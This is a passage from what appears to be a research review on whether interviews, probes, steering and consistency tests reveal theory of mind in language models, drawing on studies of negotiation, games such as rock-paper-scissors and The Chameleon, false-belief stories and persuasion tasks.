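A bigger difficulty is that the same model produced both answers being compared. It produced the partner's "belief" by reading the transcript with the partner's table, and the prediction by reading the transcript with the other table. If the model tends to treat the first issue someone mentions as the most important, it will do so both times. The two answers will then agree, though both may be wrong, and this could produce a gap like the one between 72.5% and 51.2% without any reasoning about what the partner thinks.

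The existing data could help show the extent of this. The first two versions of the question ask the same model about the same person, once as a negotiator and once as an outsider. If those two answers agree about 72% of the time, the second-order answers match the partner's report about as often as the model's own two answers match each other. If the two answers almost always agree, something lowers the second-order score, perhaps the influence of the reader's own true priority.

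Li and colleagues acknowledge that all the results come from one reader and call a second one the obvious next step. A second reader would help, though perhaps less than hoped. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Two different readers could therefore misread a transcript in the same way, especially if both are accurate in general.

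This experiment can only partly separate reasoning about the partner from reading the transcript, because everything the partner knows about the agent's priorities comes from the conversation, apart from what the partner's own table may suggest. An agent that predicts the partner's belief from the conversation is therefore using the right evidence. To show that the agent also reasons about the partner, a test needs cases where the transcript supports one conclusion but the partner has reached another for a reason the agent can see.

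Accuracy about the partner was only weakly related to the quality of the deals. Li and colleagues split the negotiations at the median accuracy. The more accurate half wasted 20.0% of the available value and captured the compatible outcome in 26.7% of deals, compared with 21.3% and 18.8% for the less accurate half. Even this small difference may come from the transcripts, because agents that state their wishes clearly make better deals and are also easier for a later reader to understand.

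### One author or two

How much a transcript reveals about anyone's theory of mind also depends on who wrote it. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of producing a conversation between two characters with private goals. In the first, one model was given all the information about both characters and wrote the whole conversation. In the second, two agents took turns, and each saw only its own side's information. The third also used two agents but showed each of them the other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

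| How the conversation was produced | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, each with its own information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two agents, each shown the other's information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One all-knowing writer | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Giving separate agents information about the other character closed about nine tenths of the gap between them and a single scriptwriter for Mixtral, but only a third for GPT-3.5. Most of GPT-3.5's advantage as a scriptwriter must therefore have come from controlling both characters, so that neither had to persuade the other. When characters haggled over second-hand goods, 94% of the scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of the conversations between separate agents.

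In another scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. Each has a list of five friends with their hobbies and employers, and only Jacob is on both lists. In one script, Donovan asks almost at once whether Benjamin knows Jacob. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script and 39% of the way through a conversation between separate agents. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on such scripts, it learned to guess names with the same confidence, but as a separate agent it could not know which name to guess. Its results in these cooperative scenarios barely improved. In the haggling scenario, it closed a sale 93% of the time after this training, probably because it had learned to be agreeable.

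These models are old, and the performance of stronger ones may drop less when they have to work with separate information. But the problem for interviews doesn't depend on the model. A reader who sees Donovan's opening question will infer that he suspected Jacob was the shared friend, though nothing in the story gave him reason to. The question reflects what the scriptwriter knew. In an interview about such a transcript, Donovan would get credit for an insight that no participant had.

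Researchers don't always report which method they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code to find out how Smallville generated its residents' conversations. In the first version, a single request to the model produced both sides of a conversation, and later versions worked differently. Each agent in *Mind or Message?* had only its own table, so the transcripts don't have this flaw.

Separate agents can still see the same messages. The framework that Zhou and colleagues used shows every message to every agent, so a third agent would see what the other two say in private. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) adds direct messages that reach only the listed recipients. A researcher could have one agent tell a second, but not a third, that its priorities have changed, and then ask the second what the third believes those priorities are. The second agent would answer wrongly if it relied only on the latest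 message, so it would have to consider who had received that message.

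## Whether answers match the model's internal states and its other answers

If the second agent answers correctly, it may have reasoned about who had received the message or reached the answer some other way. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models to researchers' failure to say whether a model must match only people's answers or also the computation behind them. Some researchers also require the computation to be a theory. On this view, a person has a general model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and runs it backwards to infer beliefs and desires from what someone has done. But people may instead imagine what they would do in the other's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states.

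An interview can show that a model's answers match people's answers, or the facts, on the kinds of question the researcher asked. Altered stories and swapped point tables can rule out particular shortcuts, one at a time. To support a claim about how the model computes its answers, researchers need other evidence. They can examine the model's internal states while it plays, or check whether its answers to different questions are consistent.

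### What a respondent can report about itself

Many interview questions concern the agent itself, such as what it believed at turn ten or why it made an offer. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe how they arrive at their own judgements. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), participants in the reviewed studies could describe what they had decided, but their explanations frequently missed what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people instead base their explanations on context and general beliefs about how decisions are made, which would make explaining oneself much like explaining a stranger.

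*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds, citing later research, that people may accurately report the information they considered but be wrong about how it affected their decision. If models are similar, they are more likely to answer "What did you know about the employer's priorities?" accurately than "Why did you give way on location?"

A model's report about itself may be correct without coming from introspection. One model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a later finding that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

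Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested for this by comparing a model's reports about its internal states with the predictions of a simple classifier that sees only the input. If the classifier is as accurate as the model, the reports are not evidence that the model has access to those states. They applied the test to an experiment on conflicting beliefs, such as when a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but the prompt supports Rome. The original researchers had measured the strength of each belief inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. On one measure, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The classifier did at least as well as the models in the other three comparisons.

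Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had to detect tampering with their internal states. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in that condition too, so they may notice something unusual without knowing its source. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise notes that models detect a change far more reliably than they identify it.

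Training can improve self-reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. Singh and colleagues note that such a model may just be simulating its own response, which requires no separate ability to monitor its states. Such a simulation would still be useful in an interview about what an agent would do. But most interviewed agents have had no such training, and in *Strangers to Themselves* an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

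### Three games with hidden facts

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used linear probes to read information directly from models' internal states and compared it with what the models said. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every fragment of the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones, leaving the language model unchanged.

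Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played three games. In a repeated game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In simplified poker, three players each hold one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

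The models had to infer the opponent's probabilities, the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. The probes read the hidden state just before the model chose its action. To get verbal answers, Sobotka and colleagues gave the model the same record followed by a question, such as which card Player 0 was most likely to have, and told it to give only the answer.

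The probes were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of the five comparisons, and some verbal answers were barely more accurate than always giving the most common value. The verbal answers were more accurate only for the secret word, for which the researchers had not trained a probe. Because the possible words change from game to game and have no natural order, the researchers instead measured how closely the hidden state resembled the model's own representation of each word. This cruder method probably explains the exception.

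Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded estimates "internal beliefs", a game-theory term for estimates of hidden facts that matter for good play. None of the five facts is another player's belief. Working out a card from someone's bets may involve thinking about why they bet, but the card is not a mental state. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether an interview reveals what a model has worked out than of whether the model has theory of mind.

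### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

A probe might calculate the answer itself from facts the model merely stores. To check this for Llama in the repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor on the raw game information, including the payoffs and past actions, instead of hidden states. This control predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, since one can estimate them by counting how often the opponent has played A. It predicted the Nash equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe did much better.

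For example, in one game the model gets 3.7 points if both players choose A, 9.1 if only the model does, 8.5 if only the opponent does, and 4.2 if neither does. The opponent loses the same number of points. In equilibrium, the opponent plays A with probability (9.1 − 4.2)/(9.1 − 4.2 + 8.5 − 3.7), or about 51%. A linear predictor can add and subtract payoffs but can't divide one combination of them by another. If this probability can be recovered from the hidden state with a linear predictor, the model must have done at least some of the calculation.

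The raw-information control does not cover poker, where some of the probe's advantage may come from having learned the players' habits in training. The probe was trained on about 1,300 games between copies of the same model, enough to reveal how that model tends to bet with a high card, while the model answering the verbal question had no such examples. Running the control on poker would help to show whether this explains part of the advantage.

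The format of the verbal question may also have lowered the models' scores. They had to state an opponent's probabilities after 27 rounds without writing out any working, which requires counting, an auxiliary task demand, as well as inference. When Sobotka and colleagues put the verbal questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, the answers were much more accurate in almost every case. Outsiders can't read these models' hidden states, so it is unknown how much of the gap between hidden states and answers remains.

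Sobotka and colleagues also cite evidence that models can give plausible reports with no causal connection to what happens inside them. But in most of the cases they traced through the layers of Llama and the other models, they could decode what the model would say if asked more easily than they could decode the truth. This suggests that the models did not simply invent their answers when asked, and that even a less accurate answer can reflect something present in the model when it acts.

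### Beliefs that stop keeping up

The decoded beliefs became less reliable during long games. In one version of the repeated game, the prompt described two possible opponents, for instance one that plays A 28% of the time and another that plays it 63% of the time. Whether in round 2 or round 15, each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the 63% player by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each B should multiply them by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51.

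Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between these ideal changes and the changes in the decoded beliefs. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. In later rounds, Llama still tended to update in the right direction, but too little. The verbal answers followed the ideal less closely from the start and also got worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deteriorated more slowly.

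The prompt contained the full history throughout. However, a probe on Llama's hidden states learned to recover the opponent's first and latest actions much faster than those in between. A model questioned after a long game may therefore give an outdated answer even though the history in its prompt contradicts it. Asking copies of the agent the same question at several points in the game would show when its beliefs became outdated.

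### Better beliefs than moves

The second gap is between the beliefs decoded from a model and the model's actions. For the repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given the decoded belief about the opponent, and compared its expected payoff with that of the action the model took. Acting on the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games.

That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the researchers compared a single best action with the probabilities the model gave to both actions. A model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still count as having room to improve. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to perfect play, which would correspond to choosing the better action about 67% of the time if every game had the same amount at stake. Acting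 on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, bringing Llama about 97.5% of the way to perfect play.

Not all of this loss comes from ignoring beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of games drawn this way, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, the model gets 9.6 or 7.9 points for B and 4.2 or 4.4 for A, so a model that chooses A has misread or ignored the payoffs. Llama was also biased towards the letter A, even when the researchers swapped the labels. Separating the games where the best action depends on the opponent from those where it doesn't would show how much of the loss comes from failing to use beliefs.

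The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, which changed the models' play considerably and reduced the bias towards A, but did not consistently improve their payoffs. The newer GPT-5.4 mini came much closer to acting on its stated beliefs. Following them would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

### Information that the model may never use

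A linear probe can show that information is present in the model's hidden state, but not that the model uses it to choose an action. Sobotka and colleagues reply that a model that ignored the decoded estimate would still be failing to use accurate information, since every part of the model that reads the hidden state begins with a weighted sum similar to the probe's. This reply is a good explanation of why the model plays badly. It is less convincing as a criticism of interviews, because an answer that leaves out unused information may accurately describe what the model based its action on.

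Steering can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers to the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Sobotka and colleagues used the probe's weights as the pattern, for instance to make a model treat its opponent as holding a higher card. They then checked whether its choices moved towards those it made when the opponent really held such a card. In the repeated game, the choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, and for the models in The Chameleon, the result was close to chance.

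Weak steering does not prove that the model ignores the information, because a good pattern for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. For example, if an outdoor thermometer reads too high in sunshine, you can correct its reading using a light meter, but covering the light meter won't warm the air. A probe can likewise use numbers that only help it cancel out noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best pattern for reading was not the best for steering. Patterns closer to the difference between the average hidden states for the two cases steered better. Sobotka and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how much the models used their beliefs, although game beliefs could behave differently from sentiment.

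### Two points of view in one model

Earlier work applied probes and steering to false belief itself. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the small model Mistral-7B stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes to decode whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

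The design rules out simple cues. "Almond milk" matches Noor's belief in one version of the story and contradicts it in the other, so a probe that detected only the type of milk, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would be right half the time. The probes could decode the facts from many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text. They could not decode Noor's belief from most heads, but they did so with over 80% accuracy from a group in the middle layers.

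Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B towards the case where the character has a false belief. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random steering | 97% | 33% | 32% |
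| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral improved, getting both versions right for nearly twice as many stories. DeepSeek mostly shifted its answers towards false belief, much as o3-mini did when it reasoned for longer. Steering can therefore change a model's answers to a theory-of-mind test without making it better at distinguishing the two cases. In Mistral, the pattern found with belief questions also slightly improved action prediction, raising accuracy in false-belief stories from 30% to 40%.

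In a later experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Chulo and Joshi steered another small model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on 1,000 such stories from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to emotional processing, because probes for perceiving and valuing emotions responded more strongly after steering. But the probes could have detected a side effect of steering that didn't help improve the answers.

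### Following a belief to the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps from story to answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a story like those they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. They propose that, to answer, it first uses these labels to find that the answer is "the second drink", then looks up which drink that is.

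They tested this by copying part of the model's internal state from one story into another. Suppose the answer to the story they copied from is tea, the first drink mentioned there. If the copied state contains "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only "the first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in its own story, which is wrong for both stories. When they copied the state from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied it from after layer 56, the model answered "tea". Changing the order labels therefore changed the answer as predicted. A probe could have found these labels without showing that they affected the answer.

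This is good evidence that the model uses a general procedure for such stories rather than a memorized answer. However, each experiment used 80 examples with the same structure, all of which the model had answered correctly. In these stories, Carla's belief about the cup also follows from her own actions, so the model only needs to match people, objects and drinks. A harder set adds statements such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", and the model uses a further step to retrieve what Bob saw. Even there, the model doesn't have to infer who can see what. Newer models got that inference wrong when Adu's flower lay in plain view on a suitcase. The experiments also don't show that people follow the same steps.

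### Do the answers fit together?

Researchers can also test whether a model has a theory of mind without examining its internal states, by checking whether its answers are consistent with one another. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, reasoned that someone with a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions should be able to apply it across different situations, both to predict actions from beliefs and desires and to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Their standard does not require the model's theory to match people's.

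In the prompts, an invented character named Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason likes at least one of the fruits, and his beliefs about what the containers hold may be wrong. Combining every possible belief, desire and actual content gives 243 prompts (9 × 3 × 9), and in each the model must predict which container Jason will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks it holds a fruit he likes and the box doesn't. This is true in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time.

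GPT-4o did better than that rule. Its predictions agreed more closely with a program that took beliefs, desires and effort into account than with versions that left some of these out. On this evidence alone, it might seem to have a theory of mind.

Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same problem to a film festival. Genres replace the fruits, and waiting replaces walking, with one film starting in five minutes and the other in 90. Every prompt in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other. They also reversed the questions, giving GPT-4o the character's action and asking what he believed, what he wanted, or both. The table shows how well its answers in one setting predicted its answers in the other, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

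| Question | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What will he do? | 0.48 |
| What does he believe? | 0.78 |
| What does he want? | 0.18 |
| What does he believe and want? | 0.39 |

They also checked whether GPT-4o's predictions of actions were consistent with its inferences about beliefs and desires within each setting. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and GPT-4o gives a 10% chance that he will walk to the basket if he likes both fruits, 80% if he likes only apples, and 10% if he likes only oranges. If he does walk to the basket, and the three preferences were equally likely beforehand, GPT-4o should give an 80% chance that he likes only apples. An answer of 40% might look reasonable alone, but it would be inconsistent with those predictions. GPT-4o's answers failed this test in both settings. They also failed a more lenient test, which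 required only that GPT-4o predict the action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred to explain it.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. The inconsistency within each setting supports this better than the comparison between settings. A 90-minute wait may feel much more burdensome than a 50-step walk, so someone with a good theory of mind could predict different choices in the two settings. The researchers also expected correlations close to 1 but did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers might not be perfectly consistent either.

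The result is also old. Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and first published the study in 2025. The 2026 version of the study still covers only that model. They expected other models to perform similarly but left the question open, and a reasoning model that works through the costs and preferences in writing might well be more consistent.

The method would suit interviews because it needs no answer key. After a negotiation, a researcher could ask separate copies of an agent what its partner wanted, what the partner believed, and what offer the partner would make next, then check whether the answers are consistent. But an agent that always assumed its partner shared its own preferences could pass every such check and still be completely wrong about the partner.

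## Whether answers predict what the agent does

People tend to use what they know about an opponent. Someone who has noticed that an opponent always plays Rock will usually start playing Paper, so asking people about an opponent also reveals something about how they will play. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models often fail to use what they know, and that most theory-of-mind tests for them are therefore broken. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. An interview measures only literal theory of mind.

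### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns one point, a tie earns nothing, and a loss costs one point. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the points a perfect player would have earned minus the points the model earned. A perfect player wins every round, while a model that moves at random averages zero points, so its regret is one point per round.

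The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's next move. They then calculated what the model's regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to the move it predicted.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps tallies | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
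| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 70B predicted nearly every move but played about as well as a random player. Sobotka and colleagues similarly found that models failed to act on beliefs decoded from their hidden states. In Decrypto, the model playing Alice kept giving hints that it predicted would let Eve, her opponent, guess the code.

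Playing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of this game, and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues consider the objection that an AI system should aim for such play, and reply that it protects against the worst possible opponent, whereas models mostly deal with people and other agents who don't play perfectly. Playing this way makes little sense against an opponent who has played Rock dozens of times in a row.

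The high prediction scores depend on how the researchers obtained them. Mixtral was right 96.7% of the time when they used the probabilities it gave to the possible next moves, but 59.6% when they asked it to predict the move. When it reasoned in writing first, it was right only 33.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The highest score may measure only the ability to continue a long run of Rocks, which is easy for a model trained to continue text. An interviewer would have asked for the prediction and got a much lower score.

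Regret also measures more than theory of mind. When the researchers told Llama-3 70B its opponent's next move, leaving it nothing to infer about the opponent, it still lost 0.238 points per round compared with perfect play. The tallying program lost only 0.083, although it started with no information about the payoffs or the opponent. The researchers attribute the model's loss to difficulty in reasoning over the long record of the game. Telling the model to maximize its reward reduced the loss to 0.153.

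The small reasoning model in the last row of the table, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, shows the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly but predicted only 63.7% of the moves. It played much worse, with a regret of 0.906, against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own moves.

Neither measure requires a model to attribute mental states, since a model can beat an opponent that always plays Rock by counting the opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about whether a model adapts, not whether it has an explicit theory of other minds. To choose suitable games, they propose taking the best strategy against one partner, using it against another partner chosen at random, and calculating the average regret. In their version of rock, paper, scissors, the average regret is one point per round, because the old strategy is equally likely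 to win, tie or lose. In a game where the average regret is close to zero, one strategy works well against every partner, so playing well is not evidence of adaptation.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar gap between models' answers about the same story. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould and whether she would pay for the can or report the mould. They also told the models that she had paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers considered valid.

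| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Larger models had the same difficulty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (added in a later version of the study) all scored above 95% on awareness but at least 30% lower on behaviour. The highest behaviour score that Gu and colleagues highlight is 84.1%, from o1-preview. They conclude that models can infer what Mary knows but struggle to apply that inference.

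However, as in the faux pas test, the right answers never change. The main character is always unaware of the problem, acts accordingly, and acts reasonably. A model that answered "no" to every awareness question would score 100%, so part of the gap could come from a bias that favours the right answer to one question but not the others. A bias would also explain why some models score far below the 50% expected from guessing. Each story opens with the hidden problem, and a model may answer as if a detail mentioned so prominently must affect what happens next. True-belief versions, in which Mary sees the mould, would reverse all three right answers and expose such biases.

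### Ask, tell or pass

In the questions about Mary, the model still only has to describe someone else's behaviour. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) gave models a reason to act, using a text-based game in which the model and its teammate, B, play against C and D. Players put objects into containers, move them, and enter or leave a room. Players in the room see everything that happens there, while those outside learn only who enters and leaves.

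At the end of each scenario, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model can ask another player what a container holds, tell another player, or pass. Half a point is deducted for asking or telling, but not for passing.

Suppose B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves, and D then replaces the apple with a ball. If B has to name the contents of the bag, telling B about the ball loses half a point but should gain a whole one. If nobody had touched the apple, telling B what was in the bag would lose half a point without gaining any. Each of the four tasks compares situations like these.

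| Task | When to ask or tell | When to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model left while others stayed, so the contents may have changed: ask B | The model saw the final placement and stayed |
| Teammate's knowledge | B missed a change: tell B | B saw the final placement and stayed |
| True or false belief | B has left and is now wrong: tell B | B has left but is still right |
| Teammate or opponent | B can supply or needs the information: ask or tell B | Only an opponent can supply or needs it (lying to an opponent who has to answer also counts as correct) |

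Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, presenting each scenario ten times with different objects and containers. Ten people, recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, saw each scenario once. They did well on all four tasks, but they were probably more attentive than most people, so Ackerman uses their results only to show that the instructions are clear and the tasks possible. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% on each task.

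The models either gave only an action or wrote out their reasoning first. According to Ackerman, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance without written reasoning, though the detailed results include exceptions, such as GPT-4o's score of 90% on the teammate's knowledge. The most recent models matched people on the tasks about others, but none did much better than chance at noticing that its own information might be out of date. A similar ability to recognize one's own ignorance also seems to develop late in children, after the age of five. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks.

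To find out whether the models lacked the belief or failed to use it, Ackerman asked some of the more capable ones for one-word answers to questions about the same scenarios, again without a reasoning trace. In a separate test, Ackerman replaced the story in the prompt with a list of what each player knew or believed.

| Model | Says what B wrongly believes | Chooses the right action, true or false belief | Chooses the right action when beliefs are listed |
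|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.0% | 56.7% | 100% |

These models answer the interview questions equally well, but they act differently because models without a trace tend to tell B the answer whether or not B needs it. In one scenario, B had watched someone put an orange in the bag, yet Claude Opus 4.6 without a trace told B that the bag held an orange. With a trace, it took into account what B had seen and passed.

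However, the first two columns overstate the gap because the first column's question covers only scenarios where B is wrong. A model that always tells B the answer acts correctly in those scenarios and fails in the others. The task on the teammate's knowledge allows a fairer comparison. When Ackerman asked whether B knew for certain what the container held, the models were right 95.0% of the time on average, and a slightly larger group of models chose the right action 89.3% of the time.

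These models can usually turn a belief into an action when the beliefs are listed for them. The seven weakest models that were still available improved only slightly with the list, from 42.9% to 50.2% on the task about true and false beliefs, although they could identify B's false belief 78.6% of the time. They seem to have had trouble choosing an action even when they could identify what B believed.

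The right action is less obvious in the self-knowledge task. Suppose the model sees an apple go into the box and leaves while the others stay. Asking B loses half a point but should guarantee a correct answer, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing and later answering "apple" earns a full point if the apple is still there, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 50%. A model that puts the chance at 70% should pass, but Ackerman would count this as a failure to recognize its own ignorance.

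Here, the verbal question is better evidence than the action. When asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, the models answered correctly only 61.5% of the time, and a calculation about points can't explain those errors.

### More events or more changes of belief

A model could choose the right action by following a pattern, such as telling B the answer whenever B has left the room. To investigate this, Ackerman made the scenarios harder in two ways. One set added events without adding changes in knowledge or belief for the model to track. Another had the same number of events as its comparison set, but more of them changed what someone knew or believed. For example, B might miss one move that makes B's belief about the bag false and another that makes it true again.

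For models without a reasoning trace, adding events that affected nobody's beliefs had small and inconsistent effects on scores, while adding changes of belief lowered the scores of those that had previously done well. If the models were matching surface patterns, the irrelevant events should have confused them too. Ackerman suggests that these models do track beliefs but can track only a limited number at once, rather like people using working memory.

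The result is suggestive, but the bag's contents are also harder to follow when an apple leaves and returns, so the models may have lost track of the apple rather than B's belief. Asking them what the bag contains in the harder scenarios would help distinguish these explanations. Ackerman also searched four large collections of training text for distinctive phrases from the game and found very few, so the models are unlikely to have memorized its wording.

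### Finding out what will persuade someone

In the container game, the model can correct B's belief by stating a fact. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested whether a model could work out which facts would change someone's mind. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows all the proposals' effects, while the target knows only some of them.

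The target is a program that believes what it hears, chooses rationally, and describes its knowledge and preferences if asked. Suppose it dislikes fast development, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A instead of C. The persuader can't lie, but it can reveal that A slows development and C speeds it up. If it also reveals everything about B, the target will choose B, so the persuader has to select facts according to what the target knows and wants.

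When the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, succeeded in 78% of games, compared with 22% for people. When the persuader had to find out what the target knew and preferred, people succeeded in 29% of games, significantly more often than o1-preview, which did no better than the 10% expected by chance.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of others that leads them to ask about preferences. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview could reason well about the target's mind once it had the information but often didn't ask for it, a failure that resembles the one in Ackerman's self-knowledge task. A questionnaire that supplies the relevant facts in a story would miss this weakness. However, people's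 results were unimpressive, and seeing the target's preferences did not significantly improve them.

Success in persuading real people would be harder to interpret, because a good standard argument may work on many listeners with different beliefs. *MindGames* controls for this by varying what the target knows and wants. The title of a later paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), states this concern as a conclusion.

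### Creating a belief without words

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally–Anne task. They told a model which beliefs to produce, rather than asking it what Sally believes, and let it move people and objects between rooms. To make Sally believe wrongly that a clock is in the kitchen, the model could let her see it there, send her out, and then move the clock. Some goals involved second-order beliefs, and some required several beliefs at once.

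For every goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which somebody had already achieved it, and asked the model about the resulting beliefs and facts. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

| Model | Passed the questions | Achieved the goal | Achieved it where it passed the questions | Achieved it where it failed the questions |
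|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

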